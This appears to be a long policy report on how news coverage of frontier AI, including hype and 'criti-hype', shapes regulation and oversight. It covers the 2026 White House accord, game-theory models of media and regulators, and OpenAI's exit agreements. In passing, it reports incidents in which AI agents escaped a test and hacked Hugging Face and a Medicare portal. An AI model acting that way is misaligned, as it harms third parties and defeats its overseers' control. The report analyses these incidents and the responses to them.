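On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. It commits each company to four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors.

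Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump presented it as proof that the industry could govern itself and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord names no incident, but according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it promises controls to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which is probably a response to the summer's break-ins.

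The accord may not produce independent oversight, though. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, and contains no penalties. Amodei called it only a start. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

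Alarm about safety also did not stop Trump from describing AI as a race. At the signing, he said that whoever won at super intelligence would win altogether and that there would probably be no second place. OpenAI launched several new products the same day, including a personal assistant that can act more independently. Partway through Altman's presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. An official following the news that Tuesday would have seen the launch, the investigation and a promise of self-regulation within a few hours.

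### What officials cited

| Date | Official act | What officials cited | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 September | European Commission's requests to more than 30 companies | No incident at first; Virkkunen later cited several | Powers scheduled since 2024 |
| 21 September | Australia joins a call for control of frontier models | The Medicare breach | A Finnish and Norwegian initiative |
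| 24 September | Australia announces its taskforce | The breach and OpenAI's delay | Two new AI agencies |
| 29 September | White House accord | No named incident, but the text covers unintended hacking | Voluntary government reviews of new models |
| 6 November | Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | The incidents, some of which it had learned of from the press | Analysis of the companies' earlier replies |
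| December or January | Planned EU investigations | The incidents, according to Bloomberg's sources | The same inquiry |

Officials who gave a reason for acting nearly always cited an incident, and none cited the amount of news coverage of AI. This is weak evidence against an effect of coverage, because officials who acted in response to coverage would be unlikely to admit it.

After the launches of ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Mythos, officials mostly dealt with personal data, government phones and banks' defences. After the break-ins, the Commission asked developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models once they were on sale. It also sent them guidance on how an external evaluation should work. The Commission's questions directly concerned independent oversight, unlike officials' first acts after the three launches.

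The comparison favours incidents because of when the Commission gained the power to send such questions, which it did not yet have in 2023 or in April 2026. If Anthropic had announced Mythos in September, it might have received the same letter.

America offers a clearer comparison because its law on frontier models did not change between the two events. The Mythos announcement brought bank chiefs to a meeting within days, and the break-ins led to a voluntary accord after about two months. The accord has more detail on how developers should behave, but in both cases the companies kept control of their models. So the evidence that incidents draw stronger oversight than launches comes mostly from a place that had just passed a law.

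### Criti-hype

Some critics think the alarm of 2026 was a kind of celebratory coverage. They draw on Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology who in 2021 popularised the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's exaggerated claims about its product's power. He criticised, among others, writers who believed social media companies when they told advertisers they could steer people's behaviour, and then condemned the companies for it.

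The word has since come to include companies' criticism of themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. He complains that journalists repeated odds of extinction of 10 or 20 percent without asking where the numbers came from, and he fears that people who have heard too many such warnings will stop believing even the sound ones.

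Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the press, made the fullest case against the September coverage. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argues that talk of doomsday helps AI companies by overstating what their software can do, making it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and distancing executives from their decisions. He adds that it draws attention away from duller problems, above all what he sees as the collapse of the American agencies that are supposed to regulate companies.

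An early case is GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in February 2019 that could continue a prompt with a page of plausible prose. OpenAI released a small version and withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Reporters who had seen the model wrote that it might be too dangerous to release. Several researchers objected that it was a modest step beyond published work, and that withholding it made it sound fearsome while preventing anyone from checking whether it was. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

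The term "criti-hype" describes that coverage well. It presented OpenAI as having built something extraordinary and as behaving responsibly, and readers had only OpenAI's word for both. Regulatory attention was slight. OpenAI's policy director testified before a US House committee in June 2019, but the hearing was mostly about deepfake videos.

Still, OpenAI's prediction has held up better than its critics expected in 2019. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become common a few years later, with better models, though OpenAI had expected them sooner. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos followed the same pattern in 2026, but this time financial regulators acted within days.

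### Warnings that cost something

The objection that warnings are marketing is strongest when a warning arrives with a product, as GPT-2's did. It is weaker when the warning comes from a researcher who has resigned and has nothing to sell. Coxon told readers that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he left Anthropic about three weeks before Basu reported on a leaked prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing employees keep their shares.

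Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, replies that people like Coxon speak up only after years of earning a great deal of money. That is partly fair, but a person can be well paid and still give up a lot by leaving. He also stresses that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, but leaves out the earlier part of Coxon's three years of research at the two companies.

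Bode's main factual charge is that Coxon had no evidence that software was about to become conscious. In the passages that Nairametrics quotes, Coxon does not say that software is about to become conscious. He warns about systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources, which they might do without being conscious.

People who accept a loss to give a warning show that they mean it, but other evidence must establish whether the warning is true. By September 2026 there was some. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent had taken, and the Australian government confirmed the Medicare breach. When Anthropic said in April that AI could attack software at a new level, sceptics could call it advertising, but by autumn the victims were describing the attacks. Bode himself accepts that the fear about automated hacking is broadly authentic.

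The disclosures also make poor advertising, because they exposed OpenAI and Anthropic to investigations and possible fines of 3 percent of annual turnover. No disclosure could count against the theory that companies use them as advertising if even an embarrassing break-in is said to promote a model by making it look powerful.

The break-ins offer less support for predictions of extinction. In the usual argument, as El Louadi (2025) describes it in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rapid self-improvement leads to a superintelligence that turns out to have lethal aims. An agent's escape from a test shows that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but it is very little evidence about whether models will improve themselves explosively. Reporters who covered the break-ins and Coxon's forecast as one story made the forecast look better supported than it was.

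Bode wrote on 24 September that nothing had changed and that nobody was putting meaningful safeguards in place. In the White House accord five days later, the companies promised outside audits, which partly refutes him. But the accord also fits his account well, because after weeks of talk about the end of the world, the President praised the companies for policing themselves.

### Do warnings of catastrophe hide present harms?

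Critics also say talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The journal Nature made this complaint in an editorial in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement.

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that such talk increases something, such as investment in AI or the prominence of technology executives, and that this increase takes attention from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. For example, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract people from current problems.

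In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's about immediate harms and the third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

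The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives p-values corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
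| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most ratings of immediate harms rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if frightening headlines distracted people from those harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

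One result in the second experiment pointed in the direction critics predicted. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a drop of 0.42 very unlikely but doesn't rule out one of 0.1. People in the second experiment rated only one kind of outcome, chosen at random, while people in the third rated all of them. Seeing extinction listed next to biased decisions may have reminded people in the third experiment of the immediate harms that critics expected them to forget.

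The experiments on regulation had the same weakness, since their questions also reminded people of the subject. Hoes and Gilardi show convincingly that people who have just read about the risk of extinction from AI do not dismiss its present harms when asked about them. They did not measure what people bring up unprompted, or what happens after months of such headlines.

The experiments also did not study governments and newspapers, which have limited staff and space and must choose which issues to focus on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, saying that the experiments count against a simple account of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

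During the alarm over escaped agents, the Commission sent requests about safety to some companies and about copyright, a present harm that Jones accuses the industry of hiding, to about twice as many. This is limited evidence that a regulator can work on both subjects when its law covers both. An administration that relies on one-page accords may be easier to distract. The accord's summaries mention cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats but not bias or copyright.

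### Have such warnings mobilised anyone?

A warning could also fail simply because it doesn't move the public, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that this has happened. The study tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall.

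The paper explains this partly by psychology. People avoid thinking about death and respond more to dangers they can picture happening to themselves. It also cites searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the letters of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

The test ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them would get people to act. A message about extinction could rank last of six and still work better than no message. The researchers work for organisations that run or advise public campaigns, and they wanted to know which message to lead with. The method is sensible for that purpose, but less suited to judging whether three years of warnings had achieved anything.

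All this predates the events of 2026, and public concern has since risen. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues nearly doubled between August and October, a period that included the Astra launch, Coxon's resignation, the news of the Medicare breach and the accord. The increase suggests that AI can rise above the low place it held among the public's priorities when the paper came out.

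This does not show that warnings of extinction have started to work. The summer's break-ins were real events with named victims, the kind of story that should move people, according to the paper. If Coxon had resigned in a year without break-ins, the public might have responded to his post as it did to the extinction statement in 2023. Famous people signed that statement and newspapers everywhere reported it, but hardly anyone searched for more. A pollster could learn a good deal by asking the people who now rank AI among their top issues what worries them. If most of them mention their jobs or their children, the paper's advice to campaigners still stands, whatever September's television interviews were about.

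## Can critical reporting do the work of a regulator?

Critical reporting can do only part of a regulator's work. Reporters can make a company drop a practice that is easy to document and cheap to change. In game-theory models, they can also make safe products profitable without a regulator, but this effect weakens as users grow complacent and depends on unsafe products harming their own users.

If critical reporting does make developers more careful, celebratory coverage could make AI less safe even without changing anyone's opinion of regulation, because customers would be unable to tell careful companies from reckless ones.

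### A market with careful and careless media

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model repeated encounters between one user and one developer. The developer has made either a safe product or an unsafe one, and the user can't tell which. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others follow either careful media, which investigate developers and usually judge them correctly, or careless media, which guess.

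Users and developers tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better, so more successful strategies spread. Researchers call this approach evolutionary game theory. The values below come from one of the paper's simulations. They have no units and are not estimates of anything in the AI industry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b_u | What a user gains from adopting a safe product | 0.4 |
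| c_u | What a user loses from adopting an unsafe product | 0.8 |
| b_c | What a developer earns when a user adopts its product, safe or not | 0.4 |
| c_c | The extra cost of making a product safe | 0.2 |
| c_i | What a user pays to follow careful media | 0.05 |
| q | The chance that careful media judge a developer correctly | 0.9 |

These values determine what each side earns from an encounter, on average:

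| The user | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −c_c = −0.2 | 0 |
| Always adopts | b_u = 0.4 | −c_u = −0.8 | b_c − c_c = 0.2 | b_c = 0.4 |
| Follows careless media | 0.5b_u = 0.2 | −0.5c_u = −0.4 | 0.5b_c − c_c = 0 | 0.5b_c = 0.2 |
| Follows careful media | qb_u − c_i = 0.31 | −(1 − q)c_u − c_i = −0.13 | qb_c − c_c = 0.16 | (1 − q)b_c = 0.04 |

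An unsafe developer earns more than a safe one from every kind of user except those who follow careful media. Those users are a selfish developer's only reason to spend anything on safety.

### How many careful readers does it take?

The paper doesn't state the following thresholds, but they follow from its payoffs.

Suppose a share y of developers are safe. A user who follows careful media then earns 0.31y − 0.13(1 − y), which simplifies to 0.44y − 0.13. A user who adopts everything earns 0.4y − 0.8(1 − y), or 1.2y − 0.8. Following careful media is the better choice when

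0.44y − 0.13 > 1.2y − 0.8

0.67 > 0.76y

y < 0.88

Once more than about 88 percent of developers are safe, users do better by adopting blindly than by reading careful media. If 95 percent are safe, for example, blind adopters earn 0.34 and careful readers 0.29. Making careful media free would raise the threshold only to about 95 percent, because even careful media sometimes warn people off a safe product. When fewer than about 30 percent of developers are safe, careful readers lose on average and would do better to adopt nothing.

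For developers, what matters is the share of users who follow careful media, which we can call g. These users adopt 90 percent of safe products and 10 percent of unsafe ones, so being safe wins a developer 0.8 extra sales per careful reader, worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If all the other users adopt blindly, they buy safe and unsafe products equally often. Safety therefore pays when

0.32g > 0.2

g > 0.625

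A selfish developer will make its product safe only if more than 62.5 percent of users follow careful media. This threshold is the same whether the other users adopt nothing or follow careless media, because neither group rewards safety.

In symbols, the condition is g > c_c / ((2q − 1)b_c), so it depends heavily on accuracy. If careful media were right only 75 percent of the time, safety wouldn't be worthwhile even if everyone followed them. Higher accuracy is hard to achieve in reporting on frontier models, because careful reporting is slow and expensive and the evidence often belongs to the company.

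### Complacency

The two thresholds create a cycle. Suppose 80 percent of users follow careful media. Safe products are then more profitable, so developers switch to them. Once more than 88 percent of developers are safe, users who adopt blindly do better than users who pay for investigations, so people stop following careful media. When fewer than 62.5 percent still do, unsafe products become more profitable and spread. Blind adopters get hurt, and careful media become worth paying for again.

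In this model, products can't all stay safe as long as safety costs anything, because people have no reason to check when every product is safe. A long run without accidents also removes their reason to check, even if nobody publishes a flattering article.

The market can also fail to recover. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues simulated 1,172,286 starting mixtures of users and developers, and 38.6 percent of them ended with only unsafe products and no adoption. For that calculation, they set the costs of safety and careful media at 0.1 each, which is lower for safety and higher for careful media than in the example above.

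With the values in the example, a small difference in the starting share of safe developers could decide the outcome. When the four kinds of user began in equal numbers, a market with 50 percent safe developers went into the cycle, but one with 45 percent collapsed. In both cases, safe developers lost ground at first because only a quarter of users followed careful media. The market recovers if enough users come to follow careful media while safe products are still available.

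The 38.6 percent figure gives every starting mixture equal weight, including very unlikely ones, so it is not the chance that a real market would collapse. It also comes from a version of the model in which people only copy one another. In another version, 100 users and 50 developers occasionally tried something at random, and the market escaped even from a starting state with no adopters and no safe products.

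The paper has no data on real users, so the cycle is only a prediction about AI. It is a plausible one, because people rarely look up the safety record of a product that has worked well for years.

### An outlet that always says "safe"

The model has no celebratory media, but we can add an outlet that calls every product safe. Its followers adopt every product, so they earn 0.4 from a safe one and lose 0.8 on an unsafe one, as blind adopters do. They also give developers the same incentives as blind adopters, since a safe developer earns 0.2 from each of them and an unsafe developer earns 0.4.

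The damage a celebratory outlet does depends on where its followers come from. If 70 percent of users follow careful media, safety brings a developer 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224 in extra sales, a little more than it costs. If the outlet draws 10 percent of all users away from careful media, the extra sales fall to 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192, and unsafe products become more profitable. If its followers were already blind adopters, who weren't checking for safety anyway, nothing changes.

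An outlet that calls every product dangerous also gives developers no incentive to be safe, because its followers never adopt anything. The pressure on developers comes from the difference between an outlet's chance of approving a safe product and its chance of approving an unsafe one. That difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for careful media and zero for an outlet that always praises or always condemns. Criti-hype is therefore a problem as well as flattery, because a company gains nothing from caution if reporters describe every new model as terrifying.

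An outlet's bias need not weaken its pressure on developers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume that careful media are equally likely to be wrong about safe and unsafe developers, but they suggest a way to relax this assumption. An outlet could begin by trusting or distrusting every company and change its mind only if it discovers the truth. Suppose it discovers the truth 80 percent of the time. A trusting outlet would approve every safe product and 20 percent of unsafe ones, while a distrustful outlet would approve 80 percent of safe products and no unsafe ones. Either way, the approval rate is 80 percentage points higher for safe products than for unsafe ones, so both outlets put as much pressure on developers as the careful media in the example.

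When an outlet that trusts AI companies is wrong, its followers are exposed to harm, whereas a distrustful outlet's mistakes only make its followers miss a useful product. Still, a newspaper that admires AI companies can help keep them honest, as long as it investigates them and prints what it finds.

Another assumption is that each user follows only one source. Most people see several, so the effect of celebratory coverage depends on how they combine them. Someone who reads a careful outlet and a celebratory one acts as a careful reader if she adopts a product only when both approve, and as a blind adopter if one approval is enough. If she believes whichever article she sees, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, and safety would no longer be worthwhile for developers even if everyone read the news that way.

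### Adding a regulator

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds media to an earlier model of users, developers and regulators. Media can either pay to investigate, which always leads to a correct recommendation, or guess, which damages their reputation when they are wrong. Users either follow the media's recommendation or never adopt. Regulators can pay to enforce the rules properly or save the money. They benefit whenever a user adopts a product, for example through a tax on sales.

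The researchers compared two cases, one in which the media investigate developers and tell users whether a product is safe, and one in which the media investigate regulators and tell users whether the regulator is doing its job.

| | Media investigate developers | Media investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| What can last | Safe products, users who adopt them, honest media, but no effective regulation | Safe products, users who adopt them, honest media and effective regulation |
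| Condition for developers | Safety costs less than they earn from a sale | Safety costs less than the fine for an unsafe product |
| Condition for regulators | None, since they don't invest | Regulating costs less than they gain from adoption |
| Condition for media | Investigating costs less than they expect to lose by guessing | The same |

When accurate reporting keeps unsafe products off the market, a regulator benefits from adoption whether or not it inspects. Inspecting then only adds to its costs, so it stops. If reporters watch the regulator instead, users won't adopt any products when it fails to inspect, and it loses the benefit of adoption.

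The media's condition holds only if investigating costs less than they expect to lose by guessing. In the paper's numerical examples, a guess is wrong with probability 0.5. Media that guess wrongly forgo a reputational reward and suffer a penalty. If each is worth 1, guessing loses them 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1 on average, so investigating at a cost of 0.5 is worthwhile. If investigating costs 5, the reward and penalty together would have to exceed 10. The other conditions hold easily with the paper's usual values, unless regulating costs 5, which is more than the 4 a regulator gains from adoption.

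The finding that good reporting makes regulators idle follows closely from the model's assumption that a regulator gains from sales and from catching offenders, but not from preventing harm. Real officials may care about preventing harm for its own sake, and the law that founded their agency may require them to inspect. Good reporting could more realistically have the same effect through the agency's budget, because legislators who read that the press has exposed every bad product may decide that they don't need to pay for inspectors.

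The finding about reporting on regulators also depends on the strong assumption that users will refuse a product because its regulator is weak, and few people choose a chatbot that way. Coverage of a weak regulator could still work by embarrassing officials. Some reporting on AI already examines the checks instead of the products, as The Next Web's article on GPT-6 Astra did.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. When the media investigated developers, the simulated regulators never invested, as the theory predicts. But they also mostly did not invest when the media investigated regulators, which the theory did not predict. Both results are weak evidence about real regulators, because the models were choosing between "Option A" and "Option B" in a list of payoffs.

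A regulator and the press can also strengthen each other. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an unsafe developer can expect to lose 0.1 per encounter in fines, whatever its users read. Safety is then more profitable when 0.32g + 0.1 > 0.2, so the share of users who need to follow careful media falls from 62.5 percent to about 31 percent. If the expected fine is more than 0.2, safety is more profitable even when users read nothing. A modest regulator could therefore keep safety profitable during the complacent part of the cycle.

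*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which users deal repeatedly with the same developer and trust means checking less often. Safe products became widespread when penalties exceeded the extra cost of safety and occasional checking remained practical for users. The model could also settle into a state where almost everyone uses unsafe products, which is possible when an unsafe product is still useful to its users.

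### Harm to people who never chose the product

In the model with careful and careless media, an unsafe product hurts only the person who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a health app that gives bad advice and a chatbot that leaks conversations. They say the model doesn't cover wider harms, such as copyright violations or biased decisions against minorities.

The model also doesn't cover the break-ins of 2026. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, the victims were not the people using the agents. In the model's terms, a user whose agent hacks somebody else still gets the benefit of 0.4, so blind adoption always earns that much. Careful media cost money and occasionally talk people out of a useful product, so selfish users would all stop following them, and safe development would never be profitable.

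Real customers are not that selfish, and companies fear lawsuits and investigations as well as lost sales. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that on 12 September, Altman responded to the safety concerns by promising outside evaluators more access. So bad publicity can influence a developer even when its own customers are unharmed. But it has to work through people's consciences or the threat of official action, and if a company changes course because it fears a new law, that does not show that reporting can replace the law.

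The greatest risks from frontier models fall mostly on people other than the user. A model that writes excellent code for one customer can also help someone else attack a hospital, and no product review will give that customer a selfish reason to cancel the subscription.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In one case, reporting quickly led OpenAI to drop its restrictions on former employees. On 17 May 2024, Vox described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to a passage from the article quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned.

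Altman apologised the next day. He confirmed that the provision had existed but said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. On 23 May, six days after the Vox article, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides, and removed the clause from its standard paperwork. According to NBC Los Angeles, a spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

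Vox had already published a second report by the time OpenAI sent that message. Cybernews' *OpenAI walks back restrictions in employee exit contracts* describes that report, which was based on documents from former employees. Altman himself had signed papers in April 2023 that gave the company almost unlimited authority to take back equity. If Vox had published only its first article, readers would have seen his apology but not this evidence.

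The reporting very probably caused the change. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign these terms and keep them secret, and it reversed course within a week of Vox's first article. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who want stronger legal protection, also credit media coverage in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) and say the law offered little help. They say Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign.

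However, the case fits the model poorly. In the model, a developer gives in because it loses users, but nothing in these reports suggests that people stopped using ChatGPT over an employment contract. Bloomberg describes complaints from employees, who are hard for an AI company to replace and who could see that the same terms would apply to them when they left.

The change also required little of OpenAI, which had to delete a clause and give up a threat it said it had never carried out. Vox had documents, so the facts were hard to dispute. Google's advice to put glue on pizza and Apple's Siri recordings were also easy to describe and fairly easy to fix. Making a frontier model safer, however, can mean months of delay, and a reporter has no document that proves whether the company has done enough.

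Employees were not necessarily free to speak after the ban on criticism ended. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried these employees weren't illegal.

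In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who say it punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company told him he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the dispute shows how little the 2024 reform settled, because a company that promises never to take back departing employees' shares can still decide who keeps a job.

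Officials did take up the issue. After whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements, US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman in August 2024, concerned that the agreements could stop employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. In May 2025 he introduced a bill to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending in November. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California has passed its own protections, although late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them.

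OpenAI changed its contracts in six days, while Congress had not changed the law more than two years later. For the affected employees, the press was more useful than Congress. But OpenAI's decision bound only OpenAI, while a federal law would cover every AI company in the country.

### Publicity that starts with an inspection

Evidence from other industries suggests that publicity can be powerful when a regulator supplies the facts. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about serious violations found in its workplace inspections. Because OSHA used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could study the effect of publicity almost as if OSHA had chosen the cases at random.

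After a press release about one workplace, other workplaces improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. Employers seem to have acted mainly to avoid a damaging reaction from their workers. Workers' complaints also mattered at OpenAI.

Press releases could not have replaced OSHA's inspectors, because the releases depended on inspections. Duke's Sanford School explains that the releases, which OSHA sent to local newspapers, described violations the agency had found during its own inspections. Employers also knew that OSHA could inspect them next.

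Local newspapers also seem to restrain companies when no agency supplies the story. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local paper closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. The small rise in violations suggests most companies behaved much as before, while the larger rise in penalties may mean some violations became more serious.

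These results come from places that had both newspapers and regulators, so they can't show what reporters would achieve alone. They do suggest that most reporting on frontier models lacks findings that don't come through the developer. A local reporter could print an inspector's findings about a factory on the day they came out, but when OpenAI released Astra, the findings reporters had that day, including those of outside testers, came in a document OpenAI published itself.

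## When does celebratory coverage weaken demand for independent oversight?

In experiments, articles about AI's benefits barely changed how much regulation people wanted. Celebratory coverage may have more effect when reporters present a company's own safety measures as sufficient, treat AI as a race, or have few sources outside industry and government, or when no harm is visible yet. The first of these has the best experimental support. Much of the evidence comes from other subjects, including pollution, self-driving cars and genetically modified crops, and may not carry over to AI.

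### Company measures that look sufficient

A launch story that describes a company's safety team and cautious release plan can lower demand for a regulator without making readers less worried, because they may conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's experiment didn't test this kind of reassurance, since its favourable article was about what AI could do for people.

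In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies could head off strict environmental regulation by adopting modest measures of their own. They ran experiments on three groups that demand such regulation: voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

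The results for activists and officials matter most, because activists already care about the subject and officials can act on it. But lower demand for rules isn't always a mistake, because if a voluntary programme really cuts pollution, there is less left for a law to do. The critics need a case in which people stop asking for rules even though the programme achieves little.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a Swiss survey experiment with 1,564 people, built around a national referendum on how Swiss companies behave abroad. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

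Readers of AI news have much less to go on when they judge credibility. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure what comes out of a chimney, whereas AI companies define safety, evaluate whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. They can also change the standards. The paper cites Anthropic, which revised its safety policy without consulting government bodies or the people affected, a change that outside observers called a significant weakening.

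Checking whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments takes a lot of work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using information public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over 50 percent. The scores cover only publicly disclosed actions, so some companies may have done more. A reporter writing on launch day can easily mention that a company signed the commitments, but has no time to check 30 indicators.

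A reader of that story might therefore treat a weak promise as credible. If the environmental results also hold for AI, joint pledges such as the White House accord of September 2026 should reassure people more than a single company's policy, because most of the leading developers signed the accord.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people with more trust were less supportive, but that survey asked about slowdowns and bans. If trust in companies makes little difference to support for regulation, the companies' promises may not make much difference either.

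The German survey by Cremaschi and colleagues suggests otherwise, because it linked support for legal requirements to whether people thought existing efforts were adequate. A launch story can influence that judgement by presenting the company's own work as part of those efforts, though the survey covered only public rules.

Voluntary commitments don't always reduce pressure for government oversight. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Officials described the promises as a first step, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. Announcing voluntary commitments can also draw attention to a problem that promises alone won't solve.

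Voluntary promises can be a good substitute for rules if companies are punished for breaking them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled a short race to develop AI in which companies could choose whether to commit to safety. Commitments led to good outcomes for society when other companies or an institution punished those that broke them. The White House accord contains no penalties, so this result does little to support it. Reporters could give readers most of what they need to judge such a pledge by explaining what happens to a company that breaks it.

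The evidence for this condition is moderately strong. Experiments have found the effect among voters, activists and officials, but the issues they tested were pollution and business abroad. We can only guess whether a story about an AI company's safety measures has the same effect.

### Racing China

Coverage that presents AI development as a race between countries makes regulation look like a handicap. A reader can want independent testing and still accept that it should wait until their country is safely ahead. But rivalry can also justify more government control, as it did with the bans on DeepSeek.

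GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment that comes close to testing the frame on the public. GovAI studies the governance of AI and was then based at Oxford. In 2018 it randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none:

- one urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, quoting a senior national security official
- one warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk
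- one gave the same warning, quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

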